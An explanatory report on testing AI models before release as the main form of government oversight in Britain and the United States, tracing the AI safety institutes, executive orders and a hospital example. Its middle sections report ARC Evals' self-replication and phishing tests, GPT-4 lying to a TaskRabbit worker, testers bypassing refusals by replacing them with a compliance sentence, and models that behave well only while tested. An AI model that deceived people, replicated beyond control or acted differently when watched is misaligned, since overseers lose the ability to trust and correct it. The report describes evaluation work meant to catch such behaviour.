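# Testing AI Models Before Release as the Main Form of Government Oversight

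## What is pre-release testing of AI models, and what other forms of oversight are there?

Pre-release testing means examining an AI model's abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Official documents usually call it pre-deployment testing. Developers test their own models, and some also give early access to outsiders, including two government bodies. The British government set up its body in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, was first called the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) gives the full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

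Governments can also oversee AI by requiring permits, inspecting particular workplaces, monitoring what happens after release, or investigating when something goes wrong. These methods apply to different things, and much of the disagreement about them comes from treating "AI" as a single thing.

### Model, product and use

A model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training on data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks competently. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a model is a component that becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A system in this sense is roughly what a customer would call a product. A use is what particular people do with that product in a particular place.

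*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the distinction between models and systems matters legally because such laws seek to give model providers and system providers different duties. It also finds the definitions hard to apply, since many of the terms were coined for older, simpler software.

For example, suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient and their family doctor what happened during a stay, which medicines to take and what comes next. An AI company supplies the general-purpose model. A software firm builds the product around it by adding standing instructions to the model (the prompt), a link to the patient records and a screen for editing the draft. The product is used on the ward, where a doctor reads the draft, perhaps late in a long shift, may correct it, and signs it.

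One such assistant was live at two London NHS trusts by April 2026, according to EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* (2026). It runs on commercially available, pre-trained models and counts in Britain as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest risk class, according to the minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026). Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes another drafting tool, which the college's researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and studied over 1,294 hospital stays. A Stanford pilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

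At a Dutch academic hospital, the three layers belonged to three organisations. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a drafting tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool was made by Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records. Epic chose the model, which the hospital's researchers could not change, and kept the exact wording of the prompt secret, so the hospital could not examine every part of the tool it was assessing. OpenAI had made the model for millions of users, not specifically for writing discharge letters. Mehri and colleagues concluded that European rules did not class the tool as a medical device, although the British tool that does much the same job is a registered device.

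### What testers do

Government testers concentrate on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but there is no agreed point at which the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. To choose models for testing in its first year, UK AISI used the computing power that went into training as a rough guide to which models would match or beat the best existing ones. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

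A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. In the simplest kind, testers ask the model a fixed set of questions and grade its answers using a scheme written by experts. In a more demanding kind, testers give the model tools and a task, such as finding text they have hidden in a target computer. Testers can also compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search, to see how much difference the model makes.

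In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers. An expert might spend days trying to persuade a model to give instructions it should refuse to give. The AI Security Institute found that this work gives deeper insight than automated tests but takes far more labour, so it covers fewer subjects, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

Both methods depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, added tools or further training. Without it, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers didn't try hard enough. UK AISI said in the same account that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most a well-motivated user might achieve. It also judged the science too young for an evaluation to certify any system as safe. A test measures abilities and weaknesses at one point in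 time, and finding no problem is weaker evidence that a model is safe than finding one is that it is unsafe.

### Five points at which a government can act

Some forms of oversight require statutory power, authority that legislation gives to a public body, for example to demand access to a model or forbid its release. Others can rely on consent. The table lists the five main forms in the order they would arise in a model's life.

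| Point of oversight | What it examines | Who does it | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (permission before training or release) | The developer's plans, precautions and test results | A regulator | A statute that forbids the developer to proceed without permission |
| Pre-release testing | The model's abilities and safeguards | The developer, an outside evaluator or a government body | None if the developer cooperates; a statute to compel access or hold up a release |
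| Deployment-context review (review of a particular use) | The product in its setting, with its real users and connected tools | The organisation that will use it, or the regulator for that sector | None for an organisation's own purchases; sector law for a regulator |
| Post-market surveillance (monitoring after release) | The product's effects over time | The supplier, its customers and a regulator | Little for public information; a legal duty to obtain private records |
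| Incident regime (response to failures) | Particular failures and near misses | Whoever sees the failure reports it; an investigator looks for the cause | A duty to report, and power to obtain evidence |

Licensing and testing are easy to confuse, since a licensing authority would almost certainly want to see test results. But a developer that needs a licence has to wait for it before releasing a model, while one whose model is undergoing a voluntary test can release it before the test is finished.

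Particular uses of AI are already reviewed in sectors with their own safety laws, such as medicine. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the European Union has also written requirements for a list of uses it considers high-risk, but has postponed them to December 2027, and to 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

The last two rows also have a working model in medicine. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes post-market surveillance as gathering data on how a device is performing. Since June 2025, the makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to draw up and carry out a plan for this. They must also report serious incidents to the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, investigate them, and take corrective action where needed. None of this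 applies to products outside the legal definition of a device, which can include AI scribes, the tools that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a written note. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that British health services were using 27 of them in August 2026 and that none was regulated as a medical device.

Incident reporting systems that cover AI in general are scarce. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. They define an incident as any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, damage to critical infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. An error in an AI-generated letter that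 harms a patient would qualify, whether or not the model that produced it was classed as a frontier model.

### Three faults in one hospital

Suppose the hospital's assistant has three problems. Its underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. The assistant sometimes writes the wrong dose of a drug. Several months after the hospital adopts it, the AI company replaces the model with a new version that handles the notes worse.

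Testing before release is the method most likely to reveal the biological capability. Government testers look for it, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists biology and chemistry among the main subjects of two years of tests. A licensing authority would also learn of it if it required such a test. The hospital would not, because it has no reason to question a letter-writing tool about pathogens, and the danger would come from people using the same model elsewhere. Monitoring might pick up suspicious requests, and an investigation might trace an attack back to the model, but by then the harm could be very large. That is why Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend dangerous-capability tests before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

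Government testers can measure how good a model's advice is in general, and UK AISI has included the safety of AI advice in its work. But they may miss the wrong dose, because the error may arise from the way this supplier's prompt handles this hospital's notes, and a tester who has only the model sees neither. A review of how the tool is used could compare drafts with patient records and then change the design. NHS England's minutes show that at Chelsea and Westminster, one of the two London trusts, doctors write the account of medication changes themselves because the designers kept that part away from the AI. A doctor has to check the rest. At the same meeting, a member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which speaks for patients on the use of their data, worried that doctors would scrutinise drafts less as they grew used to the tool, a problem that no test of the model would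 expose.

Even a careful review can miss a wrong dose. Mehri and colleagues had eight clinicians rate 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the AI tool, without telling them which was which. The total scores did not differ, and the raters found no invented facts in the AI versions. Twenty AI summaries scored badly for completeness, and five of those left out medication details. However, the raters did not have the full patient records, so they would have struggled to spot a plausible but incorrect dose. The study is therefore good evidence about omissions and style but rather weak evidence about doses. Monitoring after release provides some of the missing evidence. Stanciuc reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found AI scribes already in use getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. An incident regime would collect the errors that someone noticed and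 reported.

The later update is the hardest of the three for anyone who tested the original model, because the hospital no longer runs that model. NHS England tested such an update in an experiment included in the MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies for publication*. Its team replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a tool that summarises clinical notes, and compared the results on synthetic records. The summaries became more complete and more concise. They also became harder to read, which the team had not expected, seemingly because the newer model packed in more information. Another AI model scored the summaries and nobody had calibrated its judgement, so the size of the change deserves little trust, but the direction is still informative. The newer, more capable model did worse on readability, which matters to a doctor reading in a hurry, and the team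 found this out only by testing the finished tool on its own task.

A government body could test the new version before its release and still miss this fault. UK AISI also tests some models after release, and it has said that a more sophisticated approach would repeat tests after significant changes. But those tests would also normally examine the model apart from the hospital's product. Monitoring on the ward is most likely to catch the fault, and incident reports are a fallback if monitoring fails.

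The five methods therefore cover different faults, and a government would need more than one of them to catch all three. Britain and the United States nevertheless built their AI safety bodies around testing models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. The American body is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it a tiny division that assesses the safety of new AI products.

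Testing was still voluntary in both countries in the late summer of 2026. British ministers had left open the possibility of giving it a statutory basis, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The two governments had different legal systems and soon had different politics, but both made this testing central to their AI safety work. It would probably find the biological capability, but it would probably miss the wrong dose and the bad update, and developers could release a model whatever the testers found.

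## How did testing move from AI companies and nonprofits into the British government?

AI companies were already testing their models before release, with outside help, when the British government had almost nobody who could do the same. In 2023 the government adopted the method, mainly by hiring people who practised it and partnering with the nonprofits that had helped develop it. By February 2024, less than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the government's new AI Safety Institute was testing unreleased models.

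### What OpenAI's testers did

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outsiders that month to look for its weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model, then versions with some of the safeguards OpenAI was developing. The company added protections in response to their findings and ran further rounds of red teaming.

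Testers found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. On unconventional weapons, it gave useful information about equipment and facilities for rent, but its instructions were often too vague or inaccurate to follow. One tester connected the model to a search of the scientific literature, a molecule database and a chemical catalogue, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The example was benign, but someone could use the same steps to look for substitutes for a dangerous compound.

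OpenAI chose the testers and the subjects, and decided what to do about the results. It acknowledged that these choices had introduced biases. The testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought its recruiting had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The British government soon recruited from much the same groups.

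### Could a model survive on its own?

One outside team, ARC Evals, asked the narrower question of whether a model could keep itself running and spread without human help, an ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation. The team, now called METR, was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a system would have to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. The team worried that if a system could multiply outside human control, the damage would be hard to limit.

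To test GPT-4, the team linked it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They wanted to see whether the program, running on a rented server with a little money, could make more money, copy itself and become harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack (tricking a particular person into giving up a password), setting up another AI model on a new server, and hiding the program's traces. The team found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself.

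ARC reached that result without access to the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI gave it several early versions but did not let it train them further. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* notes that the final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both of which were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had seen. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and train it further for the purpose, before anyone could judge these risks reliably, but it released the model anyway. The first well-known outside test of this kind therefore examined different versions of the model from the one customers received. The difference seems to have mattered, because when Kinniment and colleagues later compared an early version with the released one, the released one completed a few more tasks.

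In one famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that, according to ARC's fuller account, a human had suggested and facilitated parts of the exchange. The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could recruit help unaided, though it is still good evidence that the model could produce a plausible lie.

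In December 2023, Kinniment and colleagues published ARC Evals' fuller study of what the models could do. The team built four agents, programs that let a model take a series of actions towards a goal. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Each agent tried 12 tasks once, and only nine of the 48 attempts succeeded. All four agents found a password stored on a computer, but none could set up a working Bitcoin wallet or count the dogs in a photograph.

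In the most elaborate attempt, the testers told a GPT-4 agent to obtain a Harvard student's login details by phishing, with the student's consent. Over more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck in a loop while trying to sign up for web hosting. The model refused to go on about ten times. Each time, the testers used a simple form of elicitation, replacing the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and letting the model continue.

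Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own. But they warned that their tests could not rule out that ability in the next generation of models, or even in the same models with better tools or further training.

METR has written that if a model poses a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". The British government adopted METR's kind of test but left the release decision with the company.

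### The argument for testing models

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) turned these early tests into a general proposal for governing AI. Its 21 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and research institutes. They reported that ARC Evals had tested Claude as well as GPT-4 before the models' wider release.

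Shevlane and colleagues start from the way developers make general-purpose models. Training gives a model many abilities at once, and its developers cannot fully predict which. Some could be dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or at helping someone acquire a weapon. A person might misuse such an ability, or the model might use it harmfully without anyone asking. They argue that developers therefore need dangerous capability evaluations, which test how much harm a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to do harm. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient for extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved.

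The paper also explains why testers should examine the model as well as its uses. The draft EU AI Act listed high-risk applications, but a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could be a threat even where the application seemed harmless, as with the biological capability in the hospital example. Shevlane and colleagues left out harm from models that do important work incompetently, such as the hospital tool's wrong dose, because they thought existing tests of accuracy would cover it. They also left out harm that depends heavily on wider social and economic forces.

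They also acknowledged that their tests could miss dangers. Testers might not foresee how a model could cause harm, or might fail to bring out an ability it has. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during the test. People might also release a dangerous model because they trust the results too much. They considered model evaluation necessary but "not sufficient", and wanted developers to monitor models after release and have systems for reporting incidents.

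Shevlane and colleagues' plan gave governments a larger role than Britain's government later took on. They suggested that policymakers require outside audits of highly capable models and state in regulation that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. They thought that in a mature system, a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator even to begin a risky training run.

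In May 2023, the proposal had little practical work behind it, mainly ARC's preliminary tests, some work by GPT-4's red teamers on hacking and buying chemicals, and projects still under way at Google DeepMind. The paper described outside auditing as under-developed. Its strength was its reasoning about why such tests were needed. The British government began building a team to run them before anyone knew how well they worked.

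### From adopting AI to testing it

The government's new body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, not as a testing laboratory. Ministers announced it in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. "Foundation model" was then a common name for a large general-purpose model. According to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the government modelled the taskforce on the one that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and wanted it to develop the safe and reliable use of these models across the economy and keep the country competitive. Safety was prominent in this plan, but largely as a condition for adoption. A launch statement quoted in UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* said that work on safety and reliability would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to adopt the technology.

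Testing became more prominent in the summer of 2023. On 12 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, partly to help build better evaluations. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

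On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. Its chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, had arrived in June and described it as a start-up inside government.

### Who the Taskforce hired

The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), which Hogarth wrote after 11 weeks, shows how little expertise the government had at first. When Hogarth arrived, only one of the about 1,500 civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused a doctorate to join in April. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get the oversight of AI right,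 and the Taskforce responded by hiring people who might be able to.

By September the team included researchers with backgrounds at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, was to be research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge would help plan the research. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from three to more than 50, then reached 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This was a reasonable way to track recruitment, but it didn't measure whether the team could find a dangerous ability in a model.

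The government could not match the industry's pay. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), Hogarth said the team's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join, and that it had to compete on its mission rather than on pay. Jade Leung, one of Shevlane's co-authors, was among those who joined. She had led work at OpenAI on how to govern very advanced AI.

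Three more of those co-authors had joined or advised the Taskforce by September. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sat on its advisory board with Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC who had earlier run a team at OpenAI. Divya Siddarth was to come on loan from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on involving the public in decisions about technology. This overlap helps to explain how model evaluation moved into government so quickly, because several people who had just made the case for it could now help a government do it. Whether the overlap also led the government to see risk as the companies did is a separate question.

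The advisory board also had members from outside the AI field. Three were senior national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to speak about using AI in places such as doctors' surgeries. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also helping to organise an AI safety summit for the Prime Minister.

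### Who the Taskforce worked with

Hogarth's team drew on outside expertise to develop its tests. It partnered with ARC Evals to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit, and planned to work with Redwood Research and a team at RAND, an American research organisation. Trail of Bits, a computer security company, would study how advanced AI might affect cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that work, had run the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, while at OpenAI. Siddarth and her colleague Saffron Huang were to develop evaluations of social effects.

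By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partners. New arrivals included Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model might deceive the people overseeing it, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a large public red-teaming event and would work on social harms. The team's interests thus went beyond weapons and self-replicating software. Chowdhury's involvement was brief, and by February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together.

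In the first progress report, Hogarth also gave the main reason for having a government team. Technical evaluations needed a neutral third party, he wrote, because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework." His argument is strong because a developer that tests its own model has a financial stake in the result and can also decide which versions outsiders examine, as happened with GPT-4. A government tester earns nothing from a release. But the Taskforce still needed the companies for access to models, and it had drawn much of its expertise from them and from nonprofits close to them. It could be neutral about whether a particular product should succeed and still lack a fresh view of which dangers to look for.

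The practical difficulty was getting access to the models. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had already committed to giving the Taskforce "deep model access". Seven weeks later, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, he wrote that the team had been working with them since June to secure it. It took effort to turn the commitment into access that researchers could use, and some companies were slow to provide it even after the new institute had opened.

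### The agreement at Bletchley

Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It opened with short demonstrations by the Taskforce's researchers on misuse, social harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth hoped the demonstrations would show other governments why they needed to act before more capable models arrived.

The summit produced two agreements. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI poses significant risks. The agreement on testing had fewer parties. According to Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), 11 countries joined this agreement, and the companies included OpenAI,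 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

This was an advance on the June promise, since more companies had now publicly accepted that governments should test their models. But Britain still had no way to make a company keep its word. The government's plan for the institute, published at the time of the summit, said only that it would "seek" the access companies had pledged to the Taskforce.

### What the new institute was for

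Ministers turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the summit. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the research and testing would move to the new body, while the department would keep the work on public-sector uses of AI and on strengthening Britain's AI industry and skills. The institute therefore took on the part of the Taskforce's original mission that had grown most over the summer.

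The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It gave the institute three functions:

- developing and running evaluations of advanced AI systems
- carrying out basic research on AI safety
- helping governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information

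The first evaluations would cover abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Under loss of control, the paper listed the ability to replicate autonomously, which ARC Evals had looked for in GPT-4 about a year earlier. The paper also listed many effects on society, including psychological harm, bias, and damage to privacy and democracy. The department expected to study some of these after models were released, using incident reports and data on how people used AI.

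The paper also gave stronger reasons for government testing than neutrality alone. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required secret information. A tester judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a chemical weapon, for instance, may need information that the state keeps from companies and nonprofits. The need for secret information is a strong argument for government testing of weapons risks, but a much weaker one for testing for bias or bad medical advice, which outside researchers can study without a security clearance.

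The department limited what the tests would mean. It said the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for release. The department chose not to take power over releases, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had wanted evaluations to feed into compulsory audits and binding rules.

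### Which of its other tasks did the institute take up?

The founding paper suggested six more activities the institute could support under information exchange. Several would have given it information about AI systems already in use. Hogarth's progress reports of February and May 2024 give an early indication of which ones started.

| Task suggested in November 2023 | What Hogarth reported by May 2024 |
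|---|---|
| A clear way for academics and the public to report harms and weaknesses in AI systems already in use | No mention |
| A process for companies to disclose information about their systems to public safety bodies | Voluntary access for testing, but no general disclosure process |
| An international panel of experts to help with risk assessment and red teaming | A panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, advising on a review of existing research |
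| Collecting and sharing data on how people deploy and use AI | A plan to study the tasks people use AI for, but no system for collecting the data |
| Sharing information between governments | Partnerships with the American and Canadian institutes |
| Technical support for other parts of the British government | More than 30 technical researchers, but no account of a separate support service |

The institute made most progress on co-operation with other governments. The two short progress reports hardly mentioned the public reporting route or the collection of usage data, the measures that would have done most to reveal harm after release. This is weak evidence that the institute did little on them, and it may have worked on either later. Still, Hogarth used the reports to advertise the institute's achievements, so he would probably have mentioned a working system.

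In February 2024 Hogarth announced that the institute had begun testing models from leading companies before release. It then had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who would lead the work on social effects, were joining as research directors. By May the institute had published its first test results, on models that were already public, and had released Inspect, its evaluation software, for anyone to use. By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

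Hogarth did not think testing models would be enough. In the AI Security Institute's May 2024 report, he wrote that many of AI's risks would come from how people deployed a model in a particular setting, and could not be found in the model alone. He said the institute would therefore start a programme to make society more resilient to those risks.

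## How did the United States come to rely on the same method?

The United States also began with promises from companies, but it briefly went further than Britain by legally requiring some of them to report test results. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made non-binding promises to the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one, how they were protecting it, and what their red teaming had found.

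The duty was a legal one, which Britain did not have, but it covered few companies, if any. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Developers had to give officials the results of their own tests but not access to the model, and they could release a model even after reporting an alarming result. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the whole order.

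### The institute and its agreements

The American government needed a new body to run its own tests. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute in early November 2023 and set it up the following February. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Christina Knight, one of the institute's early policy advisers, described its beginnings in a podcast interview, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). The institute's mandate was to advance the science of AI safety through guidelines, research and testing before release, but it had no regulatory powers.

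Some of the same people were involved in both countries. Paul Christiano, the ARC co-founder who had advised the British Taskforce, joined the American institute soon after its first director, Elizabeth Kelly. Knight recalled Raimondo often arguing that safety produces trust, trust leads people to adopt AI, and adoption leads to innovation. British ministers had said much the same when they launched their taskforce. Knight also argued for government involvement on the practical grounds that many independent researchers could not afford the computing power that thorough tests require.

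The institute concentrated on national security and public safety. Knight named three subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and the use of models to develop other models in harmful ways. She defined risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its size. By that definition, bad advice to somebody's grandmother and help with a biological weapon can both be serious, but the institute mostly looked for rare events with very large effects.

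In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their main term, which gave NIST access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The research service points out two weaknesses: the agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests, and they left out the other frontier companies. The institute tested models jointly with UK AISI before the end of 2024.

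Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the legal duty to report. The voluntary agreements survived. Knight described them as still in force in an interview after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance had called for a focus on AI's opportunities instead of its safety. The weaker arrangement lasted longer, probably because keeping it placed no burden on the new administration and it did not depend on the revoked order.

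In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a real change of emphasis, away from safety. Knight's account suggests that the work itself needed less change. She called the old name "a bit of a misnomer" because the institute had concentrated on national security from the start.

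### Executive Order 14409

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the model was part of the reason for the executive order that followed. A bank or hospital could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its systems, but an attacker could use it to freeze payments or shut down the hospital.

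A May draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump decided not to sign it, saying it might stifle innovation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites press reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, played a major part in the delay. Sacks dropped his opposition when officials cut the period to 30 days, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

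Most of the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cybersecurity. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen their own systems, sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software flaws, and promises help for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process.

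Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. This improves on Biden's order in one respect, because the tests measure the dangerous ability itself. Biden's threshold was based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But nobody outside the process can check whether a model has passed the new threshold, whereas developers could work that out for themselves under Biden's order.

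The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the government keeps the final decision. These centres already do secret work for the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers. The proposal would take longer and cost more, but it addresses the secrecy without publishing tests that might help an attacker.

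Section 3(b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who will use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in important systems.

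The 30 days are a maximum and come before this first, limited release. The public may not be able to use the model until some time later. The order does not provide for cases where the testers need longer or find something serious. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently go ahead over the government's objections, although it would knowingly risk legal and financial trouble. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some, because early access to the strongest models is valuable and the government helps decide who gets it.

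Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law and policy journal Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because it would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, not any power they have under other laws.

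*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this part of the order as somewhat ironic. The clause rejects an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but the rest of the section creates the measurement tool such an agency would need.

The order is narrower than the institute's original mandate. In the hospital example, the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring the model under the order, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. CAISI could still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. It also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service adds that the framework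 could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short.

### Intervention before the tests were ready

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The department used its power to control exports of sensitive technology, which section 3(c) did not affect. According to the Center for American Progress, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public access altogether.

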